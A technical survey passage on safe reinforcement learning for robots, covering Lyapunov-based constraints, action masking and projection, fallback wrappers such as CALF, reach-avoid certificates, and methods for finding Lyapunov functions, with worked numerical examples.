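At state s, the new policy may do worse than the baseline by up to ε(s), as measured by L. To keep L(s₀) within the budget d₀, the expected total of ε along the baseline's path must be at most d₀ − D_B(s₀). If this difference is 3 and the baseline takes 60 steps on average, a constant ε can be at most 3/60 = 0.05.

Chow and colleagues also choose ε by a linear program that maximises the sum of ε(s) over all states. In its solution, ε is zero everywhere except in the state that the baseline visits least often. If the baseline visits that state once in 100 runs, ε is 300 there. If the baseline never visits some state, the sum has no maximum. The budget still holds for any finite ε, because L is also large in states that lead to the one where ε is positive, but putting the whole allowance on one rarely visited state is odd. The versions of the method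 that use neural networks have a constant ε.

Does the set of induced policies contain the best policy within the budget? Chow and colleagues prove that it does for a particular choice of ε, if the baseline is close enough to the best policy, and they acknowledge that this is hard to check. It is also very restrictive. Let T̄ be the longest possible run and d_max the largest constraint cost of a step. The assumption implies that, in every state, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions differ by at most

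(d₀ − D_B(s₀)) / (2 T̄² d_max).

In their test problem, with a budget of 5, runs of up to 200 steps and d_max = 1, this is at most 1 in 16,000. If both policies are deterministic, the baseline must already be optimal.

The example with A and B shows why an assumption of this kind is necessary. If we treat its costs as constraint costs, L(A) is at least L(B) + 5 for every ε ≥ 0, because the baseline's path from A passes through B. Therefore, no choice of ε can allow a policy that always goes from B to A.

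### Safe policy iteration and its tests

Chow and colleagues get around this by recomputing L, as in the example. Their safe policy iteration computes L from the current policy, finds the induced policy with the lowest task cost by solving a small linear program in each state, and uses it as the new baseline. Every policy in the sequence stays within the budget, and its task cost from any state is no higher than the previous policy's, because the previous policy was one of the induced policies. The sequence may not end at the best policy within the budget. A related algorithm, safe value iteration, also stays within the budget throughout, but Chow and colleagues do not prove that it improves at every round.

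They tested both on a 25 × 25 grid, where a robot had to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. It could drive over obstacles, but each step on one had a constraint cost of 1. On 5% of moves, the robot went to a random neighbouring square. The probabilities were known, and the share of squares with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5.

Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget at every obstacle density and performed well. Safe value iteration was near the optimum when there were few obstacles, but numerical problems worsened its performance as the number of obstacles grew. The Lagrangian method, which adds a multiple of the constraint cost to the task cost and adjusts the multiplier, was usually near the optimum but exceeded the budget at high densities.

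Two methods that were more cautious respected the budget but hardly improved on the initial policy. One divides the budget evenly over time. With a budget of 5 and 200 steps, the expected constraint cost of the next state may be at most 0.025. Under this rule the robot can almost never drive onto an obstacle on purpose, even if it has not yet hit any. A Lyapunov function lets the robot use much of its budget at once when the rest of the route is clear.

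When the probabilities are unknown, neural networks have to estimate the constraint cost and remaining time used to compute L. Chow and colleagues tested two such algorithms on the same grid, once with the robot's position as input and once with an image of the map. Both algorithms started from a random policy, which could exceed the budget. Once they had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe too. The Lagrangian method often earned less reward and violated the constraint more often during training.

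Meta AI (2019), one researcher's laboratory, says the algorithms do not produce unsafe policies even during training. The proofs establish this for a finite system with known probabilities and a safe initial policy. When the algorithms use learned estimates, the evidence is experimental.

### Continuous actions

A robot's speed or torque can take infinitely many values, so solving a separate linear program for each state is impossible. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method in two ways.

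The first, called θ-projection, adjusts the parameters of the policy network after each update so that the new policy approximately meets the condition. Since there is one condition per state, θ-projection replaces them with their average over sampled states. With a constant charge, this gives the constraint used in CPO, the constrained-learning algorithm mentioned earlier, though CPO also searches for a safe step size. The proof requires the condition to hold in every state, which meeting it on average does not guarantee.

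The second, action projection, keeps a separate condition for each state and corrects individual actions. Let u be the action that the network proposes, b the baseline's action, and g the rate at which the expected next value of L changes with the action, measured at b. The linearised condition on an action a is g · (a − b) ≤ ε, and the nearest action that satisfies it is

a = u − λg, where λ = max{0, (g · (u − b) − ε) / (g · g)}.

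For instance, if b = 0, g = 2 and ε = 0.4, the largest allowed action is 0.2. A proposed action of 1 gives λ = 0.4, and the correction reduces it to 1 − 0.4 · 2 = 0.2. The 2019 report has a plus sign in front of λ, which would push the action further in the forbidden direction. The published version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, has the correct sign and can also pull the action towards the baseline action.

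In simulated tasks such as running under a speed limit and collecting objects while avoiding bombs, both methods soon brought the constraint cost below the limit. The Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit, and learners without a constraint exceeded it. Action projection often learned faster than θ-projection and violated the constraint less.

In a harder test, a robot had to find its way to a goal without a map, with a limit of 100 on the total energy of its collisions. The Lyapunov-based methods had the highest success rates, but every method exceeded the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned estimates, randomness in the task and perhaps too strict a limit. They also state that their algorithms have no provable safety guarantee, because the derivation ignores estimation errors. The phrase "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" in the 2019 report's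 abstract became "enforcing near-constraint satisfaction" in the published version.

Chow and colleagues then ran the policy with action projection on a real 150-kilogram Fetch robot. It travelled 500 metres through an office, avoiding furniture and people. Several times it found no clear path and stayed where it was. They welcome this as safe behaviour, and the constraint permits the robot to stand still indefinitely, because it has no collisions while stationary.

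### What a limit on the average permits

The budget applies to the mean over many runs. With d₀ = 5, a policy can stay within budget by hitting no obstacles in 90% of runs and 50 in each of the rest. Chow and colleagues distinguish this notion of safety from the usual one in control theory, where a constraint must hold on every run.

A limit on the expected constraint cost can also limit the probability of a single catastrophic event. The 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues adds a marker to the state that records whether the system has already entered a dangerous region, and assigns a constraint cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected constraint cost is then the probability of ever entering the region. A budget of 0.05 allows the system to enter it in 5% of runs, so even if every policy during training respects that budget, 10,000 training runs may still lead to 500 accidents on average.

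### The cheapest way to arrive safely

A second function can bound the probability of entering an unsafe set F. Suppose a run ends when the system enters T or F, and L satisfies the cost condition everywhere else. Let β be a non-negative function that is at least 1 in F and that no allowed action raises on average. If each step has a positive minimum cost, the run ends with probability 1. It ends in F with probability at most β(s₀), and its expected cost is at most L(s₀). The designer can use a fallback controller's cost-to-go as L and its probability of failure as β, so that the fallback's action always satisfies both conditions.

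The bound is on the average cost over all runs, including those that fail, and a run that crashes early may incur very little cost. If 10% of runs crash immediately at no cost, the successful runs may average up to L(s₀)/0.9.

Such a pair of functions covers every agent but does not find the lowest-cost policy. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) seek that policy among those that reach T before F with probability at least p, from every state where this is possible. An earlier algorithm, RC-PPO, addressed the same problem only for deterministic systems.

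The first certificate, v, is 1 in the target set T, 0 in the failure set F, and elsewhere satisfies v(s) = γE[v(s′)]. If τ is the number of steps taken to reach T, v(s) is the average of γ^τ over all runs from s, with failed runs counted as zero. So v(s) is never higher than the probability of success, but it can be much lower on long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps has v = 0.13 at the starting state. A learner also gets no information from v until it happens to reach the target.

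Pan and colleagues therefore propose a different function V. It equals −M in T and M in F, and elsewhere

V(s) = min{ g(s), γE[V(s′)] },

where M is a positive constant and g is positive outside T. The designer can make g grow with the distance to the target, so that a learner can tell whether it is getting closer. Wherever V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V/M.

This bound is never better than v, because it subtracts the discounted probability of failure from that of success. If the next step leads to T with probability 0.9 and to F with probability 0.1, then v = 0.891, while −V/M = 0.99 · (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.792. However, V is easier to learn. With equal training and the same correction for discounting, a simulated hopping robot reached its target in 94% of runs with V and in 32% with v.

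The correction divides −V/M by φ, the average of γ^τ over successful runs. Pan and colleagues caution that the result is not a certified bound. With exact values of V and φ, it would be a lower bound on the probability of success, because v is exactly φ times that probability and −V/M never exceeds v where V is negative. But their algorithm, RAPCPO, learns both V and φ from experience, and if its estimate of φ is too low, the result can overstate the probability of success.

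In states where the corrected estimate is at least p, RAPCPO makes one adjustment to lower the cost and another to raise the probability of success. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. In all other states, it makes only the adjustment to raise the probability. It does not enforce the required probability at every update, so it gives no guarantee during learning. Pan and colleagues prove that it converges with probability 1 to stationary points of its approximate objective.

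In most of the simulated tasks, RAPCPO had lower costs than the other methods and reached the target at least as often. With equal training, it succeeded in 78% of runs in a navigation task, compared with 62% for RC-PPO, and in 89% of runs in a flight task, compared with 74%.

The required probability p strongly affected the behaviour of the hopping robot, whose actions were subject to 10% noise. For p between 0.1 and 0.7, the robot usually reached its target at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply but the success rate barely improved. At p = 0 the robot hardly moved, because it was not required to reach the target and staying near the start had the lowest cost.

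## Ways to enforce the constraint on a learning agent

The theorems take the set of allowed actions as given. In practice the designer has to keep the learner's choices inside that set. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Method | What the agent proposes | Check | What the system executes | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed actions | One of a few control laws | A proof in advance, for every state | The chosen law, for a fixed time | Its choice and the resulting cost |
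| Masking | An action from a finite list | The predicted fall in L, for each action on the list | The chosen action | Its choice from the shortened list |
| Projection | Any torque or speed | The predicted fall in L for the proposal | The nearest allowed action | The proposal or the executed action, as the designer decides |
| Accept or fall back | Any action | A test such as "has the critic's estimate improved?" | The proposal or the fallback controller's action | Depends on the method; nothing if training is over |

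### Designing actions that descend

The pendulum agent chooses between two control laws and needs no check at run time, because Perkins and Barto proved in advance that both laws raise the energy. Full torque in the direction of motion would not be enough, because the rate θ′u at which the energy changes falls to zero whenever the pendulum reverses, and a slow pendulum can linger where the motor and gravity balance. For a torque of 0.225, they balance about 13 degrees from the vertical. A pendulum passing this angle near the bottom at a speed of 0.001 gains only about 0.0002 in energy in a second. At a tenth of that speed it gains a tenth as much, so no fixed minimum gain Δ holds in every state.

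Their solution, called modified energy ascent, sets the torque as follows for a chosen strength w:

- If the speed is above 0.1, apply w in the direction of motion.
- If the pendulum is moving more slowly, do the same, except in a narrow band around each angle where w would balance gravity. There, apply w/2.
- If the pendulum is at rest, apply w in the direction in which gravity pulls.

For w = 0.225, the band extends 3.3 degrees to either side of the balance angle. Half the torque balances gravity at 6.5 degrees from the vertical, which is outside the band. The speed of a slow pendulum therefore changes at a rate of at least 0.055. The pendulum either speeds up or soon stops and turns back, so it cannot stay near zero speed for a whole second. Perkins and Barto use this to derive a minimum gain per second that does not depend on the state.

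From rest at the bottom, one second of the weaker law (w = 0.1125) gains only about 0.006, so the two laws' shared Δ can be at most that. This limit is well below the 0.05 used earlier for illustration, and it makes the deadline from Theorem 1 at least 340 seconds.

For the three-joint robot arm, Perkins and Barto start from a controller that decreases a Lyapunov function and use it to correct other controllers. The motors first cancel gravity, inertia and the forces that depend on speed, so that each joint's acceleration equals a command. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design method for such linear systems, then gives a controller A₁ and a quadratic function L of the joint angles and speeds that decreases under A₁.

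The agent should also have alternatives. One controller moves the arm faster than A₁ and another moves it more gently. Two more fold the arm, which makes it easier to swing. These four do not always lower L. The repair works for any controller C:

- If L ≥ 0.1 and C makes L fall at a rate of at least 0.1 per second, apply C.
- Otherwise, apply A₁.

This test runs continuously while the law is active. If the agent picks a folding law, the arm folds only while folding lowers L fast enough.

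The rule sets a computable limit on the time to reach the target. With the standard formulas for the regulator, L is about 21 at the farthest starting position. It falls by at least 0.1 per second until it reaches 0.1, after which A₁ needs less than 6 seconds. Without disturbances, any agent that switches among the five laws therefore reaches the target within about 215 seconds. Under A₁ alone, the limit is about 10 seconds. Letting the agent choose other laws makes the worst case about twenty times as long, though a good learner need not take nearly that long.

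### Removing the actions that fail

A designer who has a finite list of actions and a model of the system can use masking, which predicts L(s′) for each action and removes those that do not lower L by at least Δ. If the agent picks among three actions at random with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and masking removes the second, the other two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 and become 0.71 and 0.29.

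Masking can make crude actions safe. Suppose the pendulum agent has only two actions, full torque in one direction or the other for one second. Perkins and Barto could guarantee nothing about reaching the goal with these two actions. But while a constant torque u acts, the energy changes by u times the angle through which the pendulum moves. Let θ₊ and θ₋ be the angles after a second of positive and negative torque from the same starting state. The gains from the two actions then add up to

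0.225 · (θ₊ − θ₋).

Gravity cannot reduce the gap θ₊ − θ₋ below the value it would have for small swings about the bottom, 2 · 0.225 · (1 − cos 1) ≈ 0.207. The gains therefore total at least 0.0465, so one of them is at least 0.023. This means that in every state at least one push passes the check with Δ = 0.023, and an agent restricted to such pushes gives the pendulum enough energy within 87 actions.

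A learning algorithm must also apply the mask when it estimates future costs. Q-learning, for example, values an action by its cost plus the lowest estimated cost from the next state. Suppose the best allowed action there has an estimated cost of 8 and a forbidden one has an estimated cost of 5. If the algorithm uses 5, the agent will favor states that look good only because of actions it cannot take. When the algorithm applies the mask both to these estimates and to the agent's choice of action, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions, and the usual theory of the algorithm applies.

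### Moving a proposal to the nearest allowed action

A motor can apply infinitely many torques, so there is no list to shorten. Suppose that an action a changes L over the next step by

g + h · a,

where g is the change with the motors off and h is the effect per unit of each motor's action. The descent constraint is then g + h · a ≤ −Δ. For the rate of change of L, this form is exact in many machines. If the state obeys x′ = f(x) + B(x)a, then L′ = ∇L · f + ∇L · Ba, which is linear in a. Over a step of finite length it is usually an approximation.

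Let u be the agent's proposal. The boundary of the allowed region is flat and perpendicular to h, so the shortest way from u to the boundary runs along h. Setting a = u − λh and requiring the constraint to hold with equality gives

g + h · u − λ(h · h) = −Δ.

We solve this for λ and leave the proposal alone if it already passes:

a = u − λh, where λ = max{0, (g + h · u + Δ) / (h · h)}.

For a single motor with g = 0.1, h = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, a proposed action of 1 gives λ = (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/0.25 = 2.8, so the executed action is 1 − 2.8 · 0.5 = −0.4. This action changes L by 0.1 + 0.5 · (−0.4) = −0.1, which is exactly the required descent. The action projection of Chow and colleagues has the same form, but it compares each action with the baseline's action.

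### When no action is allowed

If the motor in this example can apply at most 0.3 in either direction, no action satisfies the constraint. The best available action, −0.3, changes L by 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. A program that computes −0.4 and lets the motor cut it to −0.3 will appear to work, but L falls by only half the amount the proof requires.

With several motors, cutting the result can break the constraint even when some action would satisfy it. Suppose g and Δ are as before, h = (0.5, 0.2), each motor can apply at most 0.3, and the agent proposes (0, 0). The formula gives about (−0.34, −0.14). Cutting the first number to −0.3 leaves a descent of only 0.08. The action (−0.3, −0.25) gives the full 0.1, but to find it a program has to minimise the distance subject to the constraint and the limits together. An allowed action exists exactly when

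|h₁| · m₁ + |h₂| · m₂ + … ≥ g + Δ,

where m₁, m₂, … are the motors' limits. The designer needs to verify this in every state that the system can enter.

We saw earlier that if L must fall at every instant, the pendulum has no allowed action at its turning points. Here g = 0 and h = −θ′, so lowering L at a rate of 0.01 with a torque of at most 0.225 requires a speed of at least 0.044. Below that speed no action is allowed either, and the projection formula gives a torque that grows without limit as the speed goes to zero.

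The designer has several remedies, each with a drawback. Making Δ smaller in difficult states delays arrival. Comparing L over a longer period, as Perkins and Barto do, lets the pendulum pass its turning points but requires a prediction over that period. A fallback controller can take over, but the proof must then show separately that the fallback makes progress. If no controller can make L fall from some state, L is not a control Lyapunov function there, and the designer needs another function.

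### Control held between decisions

A digital controller picks a torque, holds it for a fixed time and then picks again. Checking the rate L′ when the torque is picked does not guarantee that L will keep decreasing while the torque is held.

Suppose the pendulum is 0.5 radians from hanging and swinging outwards at a speed of 0.1. Full torque in the direction of motion lowers L at a rate of 0.0225, so it passes a check that tests only whether L is falling. After about 0.4 seconds the pendulum turns back, and the held torque then opposes the motion. After one second, L is about 0.007 higher than at the start.

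A margin can prevent this. If L″ is at most M while the controller holds its action for a time h, then at the end L is at most

L + hL′ + ½Mh²,

where L and L′ are the values at the moment of decision. For the pendulum, M is about 0.28. If the controller holds full torque for 0.1 seconds, this bound guarantees a descent only when the pendulum starts at a speed above 0.06 in the direction of the torque. If it holds the torque for a whole second, the speed must be above 0.6.

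Perkins and Barto avoid the problem because their actions are feedback laws, whose torque reverses when the pendulum does.

The masked pushes also pass the check over a full second, because it uses the predicted value of L at the end, but L can rise before then. If the pendulum is 0.3 radians to the left of hanging and moving left at 0.1, a push to the right loses about 0.002 of energy in the first 0.2 seconds but gains about 0.035 overall. A designer who uses a sublevel set of L to keep the system away from danger must therefore allow for the largest possible rise between decisions.

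### Accepting an action or falling back

All these checks need a model that predicts how an action changes L. Another approach needs a working controller instead of a model. Malaniya and colleagues trace this approach to the Simplex architecture, which switches from an unverified controller to a certified one when a monitor predicts a loss of safety.

Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, use the agent's own critic as the monitor. The critic here estimates future cost, so lower is better. Their agent learns while it runs, and at each step it does the following:

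1. It finds the action with the lowest cost according to the last critic that it stored.
2. It tries to refit the critic to recent experience under two constraints. The estimate for the current state and action must be at least ν below the stored estimate, and it must lie between C_low|s|² and C_up|s|², where |s| is the distance from the origin, which lies in the goal set.
3. If such a fit exists, the agent's action goes ahead, and the agent stores the new critic and its estimate. If not, it keeps the old critic and the fallback controller acts.

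Osinenko and colleagues point out that constraining the critic alone would not make the system stable, because the refit can fail. The fallback provides the stability. Each successful refit lowers the stored estimate by at least ν, and the estimate cannot be negative, so at most Q₀/ν refits can succeed, where Q₀ is the estimate's initial value. If Q₀ = 50 and ν = 0.5, the agent's own actions are used at most 100 times after the first step. After the last success, the fallback acts alone and brings the system to the goal set.

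The upper and lower limits on the critic restrict how far from the origin the agent can act. A success is possible only in states where C_low|s|² ≤ Q₀ ≤ C_up|s₀|². If C_up is 100 times C_low, these states are at most ten times as far from the origin as the starting state. One action can still take the system farther, and the fallback then has to bring it back. In the worst case this happens after every success, so the bound on the arrival time multiplies the number of successes by the longest time the fallback needs.

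Osinenko and colleagues also describe the stored estimate as a multi-step Lyapunov function, meaning one that falls at least once in every period of a certain length. This cannot hold for all time, because the estimate falls only finitely often and then stays constant while the fallback moves the system towards the goal. The critic determines when the agent may act, but its values do not prove that the system reaches the goal.

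In a simulated test, CALF controlled a wheeled robot that had 30 seconds to reach a target from one starting position. A patch of ground near the direct route was costly and slowed the robot. Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target. SARSA, the standard learning algorithm on which CALF builds, never did, and a modified version of SARSA succeeded only in some runs. CALF also had a lower cost than the fallback, which took no account of the patch. In CALF's best episode for each seed, the robot went around the patch. Model predictive control that looked 15 steps ahead did even better, but it used a model of the robot and much more computation.

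### Wrapping a policy that has finished training

CALF-Wrapper, described earlier, applies the idea to a policy that no longer learns. Its critic estimates reward, so the wrapper lets the learned policy act when the estimate exceeds its best value so far by at least ν. When it doesn't, the wrapper still accepts the learned policy's action at random some of the time. Both kinds of acceptance eventually stop, so the wrapper has the same guarantee as the fallback.

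Unlike a descent constraint, the test checks whether the current state is better than earlier ones, without predicting where the proposed action leads. An accepted action can therefore undo all the progress that led to its acceptance. The proof still holds because there are only finitely many such actions.

That number can far exceed the length of an episode. In the pendulum test of Malaniya and colleagues, ν is 0.0155 and the critic's estimates cannot exceed 0. If the estimate starts at −200, the critic can accept up to 12,900 actions, but an episode has only 200 steps. The guarantee is about the limit of an endless run, so it does not imply that the pendulum reaches its goal within an episode.

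The fallback must bring the system to the goal set with probability at least 1 − ε from every state. A fallback that always applies the same rule then succeeds with probability 1, by the same kind of zero-one law that computer scientists use for random programs. The allowance ε therefore does not cover a robot that has a 5% chance of tipping over and staying down, because its chance of success is zero once it has fallen.

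Bounds on time and distance are harder for the wrapper to inherit from the fallback. In the 2025 version, Malaniya and colleagues assumed that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the fallback stays within a distance of the goal that shrinks over time. They claimed a similar bound for the wrapper with the same probability. But each accepted action gives the fallback a new starting point, from which it can fail again, so the risks can add up. The 2026 revision instead bounds the expected distance from the goal, with a bound that grows with the expected number of accepted actions. If that number can reach 12,900, the bound is thousands of times the initial distance and is of little use for a pendulum.

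### The wrapper in four simulated tasks

Malaniya and colleagues tested the revised wrapper on swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone, and steering a robot that could collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. They used policies from early, middle and late stages of performance during training, and ran each setting 100 times.

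The experiments also varied how often the learned policy's actions are accepted at random. In the "Conservative" setting, the policy acts only when the critic's estimate improves. Random acceptances alone would give it at least 10% of the steps in an episode in the "Guarded" setting and at least 95% in "Almost Open". These percentages exclude steps in the goal region, where the fallback always acts. The table shows the mean reward for the best-trained policies and the share of runs that ended in the goal set. Rewards closer to zero are better.

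| Task | Fallback alone | Learned policy alone | Wrapper (Guarded) | Policy trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) | −557 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −577 (100%) |

In these three tasks, the Guarded wrapper had a higher mean reward than either the learned policy or the fallback alone, although the fallback supplied about 84% of the actions. Apparently, a few well-timed actions from the learned policy are enough to raise the reward above the fallback's, even though the fallback then completes the task. For the treasure robot, even the Conservative setting raised the mean reward from −30 under the fallback to 23.

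When the learned policy was poor, the wrapper often earned less reward than the fallback alone. With policies from the early stage, it earned significantly less in 15 of 24 comparisons and significantly more in only one. For the underwater vehicle, the mean reward fell from −660 under the fallback to −1,889 in the Guarded setting. The guarantee of reaching the goal does not limit this loss of reward.

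With the looser settings, a guarantee of eventually reaching the goal may mean little within an episode. With the early policies, the Almost Open wrapper got the pendulum to the goal in 2% of runs and the underwater vehicle in 10%. The same theorem covers the Almost Open and Conservative settings, but for the pendulum, Almost Open allows an average of about 1,900 random acceptances in an endless run, and an episode has only 200 steps.

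The Conservative and Guarded settings reached the goal in every run at all three stages of training. Malaniya and colleagues recommend Guarded as the default, but they chose it based on these same results. Also, 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Another experiment added random noise to the critic in the Conservative setting. All runs still reached the goal, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 200 times ν. The underwater vehicle's reward fell from −560 to −658, almost exactly the fallback's reward on its own. One favorable noise draw can set a best value that later estimates rarely beat, so the fallback acts more often. The result fits the proof, since the fallback still brings the system to the goal when a bad critic lowers performance.

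The wrapper added less than 0.2 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor. It does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way, and Malaniya and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical system.

### Why a penalty does not bind each action

A designer can also add a penalty to the training objective whenever L fails to fall by Δ, for instance

k · max{0, L(s′) − L(s) + Δ}, with a constant k > 0.

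A penalty discourages violations of the descent constraint but still allows them. If k = 10 and the agent falls short of the required descent by 0.05, the penalty is 0.5, so an agent that gains 0.6 from the shortfall still does better by violating the constraint. Raising k makes such cases rarer, but a neural network still makes errors, and training minimises only an average over the states the agent visited. Once training ends, nothing checks whether the policy's actions satisfy the constraint.

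Malaniya and colleagues used this kind of training. They penalised failure to reach the goal and adjusted the size of the penalty during training, as in the Lagrangian methods mentioned earlier. The following table gives the share of runs that ended in the goal set for policies from each stage. The last column is for the policies trained with this penalty.

| Stage | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Underwater vehicle | Treasure robot |
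|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0% | 97% | 1% | 79% |
| Middle | 70% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A penalty can thus produce a reliable policy that needs no fallback once in use. At the middle stage, the penalised policies also earned more than the Guarded wrapper for the underwater vehicle and the treasure robot. But a penalty does not protect the agent while it is still learning, which is when Perkins and Barto most wanted protection.

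### Learning from replaced actions

When a filter changes an action, the learner can record either its proposal or the action that the system executed.

If the agent records the proposal, the filter becomes part of the environment. This is consistent as long as the executed action depends only on the state and the proposal. With the repaired arm controllers, for example, the agent learns the cost of choosing a folding law, including the periods when A₁ takes over. However, different proposals can have the same effect. In the one-motor example, every proposal above −0.4 results in −0.4, so a learner that proposes values around 1 gets the same result whether it moves up or down a little and cannot tell which way to improve. All five arm laws are also identical once L is below 0.1.

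If the learner records the executed action, its critic correctly learns that action's value. But it gets no data on actions the filter always rejects, so its estimates for them may be far too optimistic. A policy that follows these estimates will keep proposing such actions. Methods like PPO also use the probability with which the policy chose each action in their updates. The policy did not choose the replacement action, so that action's probability under the policy is the wrong number to use.

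Learning is also harder when the filter has a memory. Whether CALF accepts an action depends on the stored critic and its estimate as well as on the current state. CALF can therefore accept an action at one time and reject the same action in the same state at another, which looks random to a learner that observes only the state. CALF-Wrapper avoids this problem because nothing learns while it runs.

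One way to reduce the number of replacements is to penalise the learner for the proposals that trigger them. SAILR, a method that Malaniya and colleagues describe, replaces and penalises a proposal if its estimated constraint cost is sufficiently higher than that of a backup policy's action. The replacement protects the system during training, and the penalty trains the policy to act safely without it. An agent that isn't penalised for its refused proposals has no reason to stop making them, so its policy may be unsafe if someone later removes the filter.

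## Finding a Lyapunov function and allowing for model error

So far we have assumed that the designer has a suitable L and a model that correctly predicts how each action changes it. In practice someone has to find L, and every model has some error.

### Energy and quadratic functions

When a machine has no friction, its mechanical energy changes only through the work of its motors. For a robot arm, the rate of change is the sum over all joints of torque times angular speed. The pendulum has one joint, so the sum reduces to E′ = θ′u. An arm's energy is lowest when it hangs straight down. To make it settle elsewhere, the designer can program the motors to cancel gravity and act like damped springs that pull each joint towards its desired angle. L is then the kinetic energy plus the energy of the imaginary springs, and the damping makes L fall, as friction does for the mass on a spring.

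This L stops falling whenever the arm is momentarily at rest, even far from its target. A quadratic function with a cross term avoids the problem. Perkins and Barto's motors also cancel inertia and the forces that depend on speed, which engineers call feedback linearisation. Each joint then obeys y′ = v and v′ = u, where y is its distance from the desired angle and u is the command. The linear-quadratic regulator finds the command that minimises the total of, say, y² + v² + u² over all future time. The lowest possible total is a quadratic function of the state, and its coefficients solve an algebraic equation named after Riccati. Here the solution is

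L = √3·y² + 2yv + √3·v², with u = −y − √3·v,

and differentiating gives L′ = −(y² + v² + u²). L is a cost-to-go, so it falls exactly as fast as cost accrues. At a turning point v is zero, but L still falls at a rate of 2y².

Cancellation requires strong motors and accurate values for the arm's masses and lengths. A designer who can't cancel the nonlinear forces can still solve the Riccati equation for a linear approximation near the target. The resulting L decreases in some region around the target, but the designer has to determine the size of that region separately.

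### When no smooth function exists

Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 when a smooth control Lyapunov function V exists for systems of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, with no limit on u. There is one exactly when some feedback law, continuous everywhere except perhaps at the target, stabilises the system there. Eduardo Sontag later gave an explicit formula for the controller. Let a = ∇V · f be the rate at which V changes without control, and b = ∇V · g the effect of one unit of control. Where b is not zero, the formula is

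u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b, which gives V′ = a + bu = −√(a² + b⁴) < 0.

Where b is zero, u is zero too, and V falls by itself, because otherwise no control could make it fall.

Roger Brockett's condition, also from 1983, identifies systems for which this is hopeless. If a continuous feedback law stabilises x′ = f(x, u) at a point, the system must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity from states near that point with small controls. A wheeled robot at position (x, y) with heading θ obeys

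x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = ω,

where v is its speed and ω its rate of turn. Suppose it has to park at the origin facing along the x-axis. Near that state cos θ is not zero, so x′ = 0 forces v = 0, and then y′ is zero as well. The robot cannot slide sideways, Brockett's condition fails, and no smooth control Lyapunov function exists for the task. Whatever smooth V the designer tries, there are states arbitrarily close to the target where V slopes exactly sideways to the robot, so that neither driving nor turning lowers it at first.

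Drivers routinely park in such spots by going back and forth. Albertini and Sontag's Lyapunov functions, which are continuous but not smooth, cover this case. Comparing L before and after a whole manoeuvre also works, as Perkins and Barto do to get the pendulum past its turning points. Brockett's condition is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth Lyapunov function to exist, so a designer can use it only to rule one out.

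### Searching among polynomials

If the equations of motion are polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial L. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares can't be negative. The computer therefore looks for coefficients that make both L and −L′ sums of squares, usually after subtracting a small positive term from each to make the inequalities strict. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p = zᵀQz, where z is a list of products of the variables and Q is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. For a given controller, this turns the search into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. To cover every action in a range, the designer treats the action as another variable.

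The matrix grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 12 variables, as for a drone that moves and rotates in three dimensions, a polynomial of degree 4 needs a 91 × 91 matrix and one of degree 8 needs a 1,820 × 1,820 matrix. If the controller is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of L and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. Designers then usually alternate between L and the controller, fixing one while improving the other.

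The search can also fail because there is nothing to find. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011) proved that the system

x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y

converges to the origin from every starting point but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A trajectory that starts at (k, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1), so the one from (10, 10) reaches a point with x ≈ 8,100. L would have to be lower there than at the start for every k > 1, but along these points a polynomial grows exponentially in k, while at the starting points it grows only like a power of k. A logarithm grows slowly enough. With L = ln(1 + x²) + y²,

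L′ = −(x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²) / (1 + x²),

and the sum of squares in brackets proves the descent.

### Training a neural network and checking it

A neural network can represent functions that polynomials of moderate degree cannot. Training usually minimizes the average amount by which L fails to descend at sampled states. Even if this average reaches zero, we know only that L falls at those states, while the theorems require it to fall everywhere outside T.

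*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) closes this gap with a solver that searches the whole region for a state where the conditions fail. If the solver finds one, training continues with that state added to the samples. If it proves there is none, the network is a valid Lyapunov function in that region. The search excludes a small ball around the target, where the required descent approaches zero and rounding errors would make the solver keep reporting violations that don't exist.

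A grid can replace the solver if the designer has an upper bound on how fast the change in L varies between states. Suppose the changes L(s′) − L(s) from any two starting states s differ by at most M times the distance between those states, and every state lies within τ of some grid point. If L falls by at least Δ + Mτ at each grid point, it falls by at least Δ at every state. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 200 values per variable has 40,000 points for a pendulum with two state variables, 1.6 billion for four variables and about 4 × 10²⁷ for twelve.

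### Value functions from reinforcement learning

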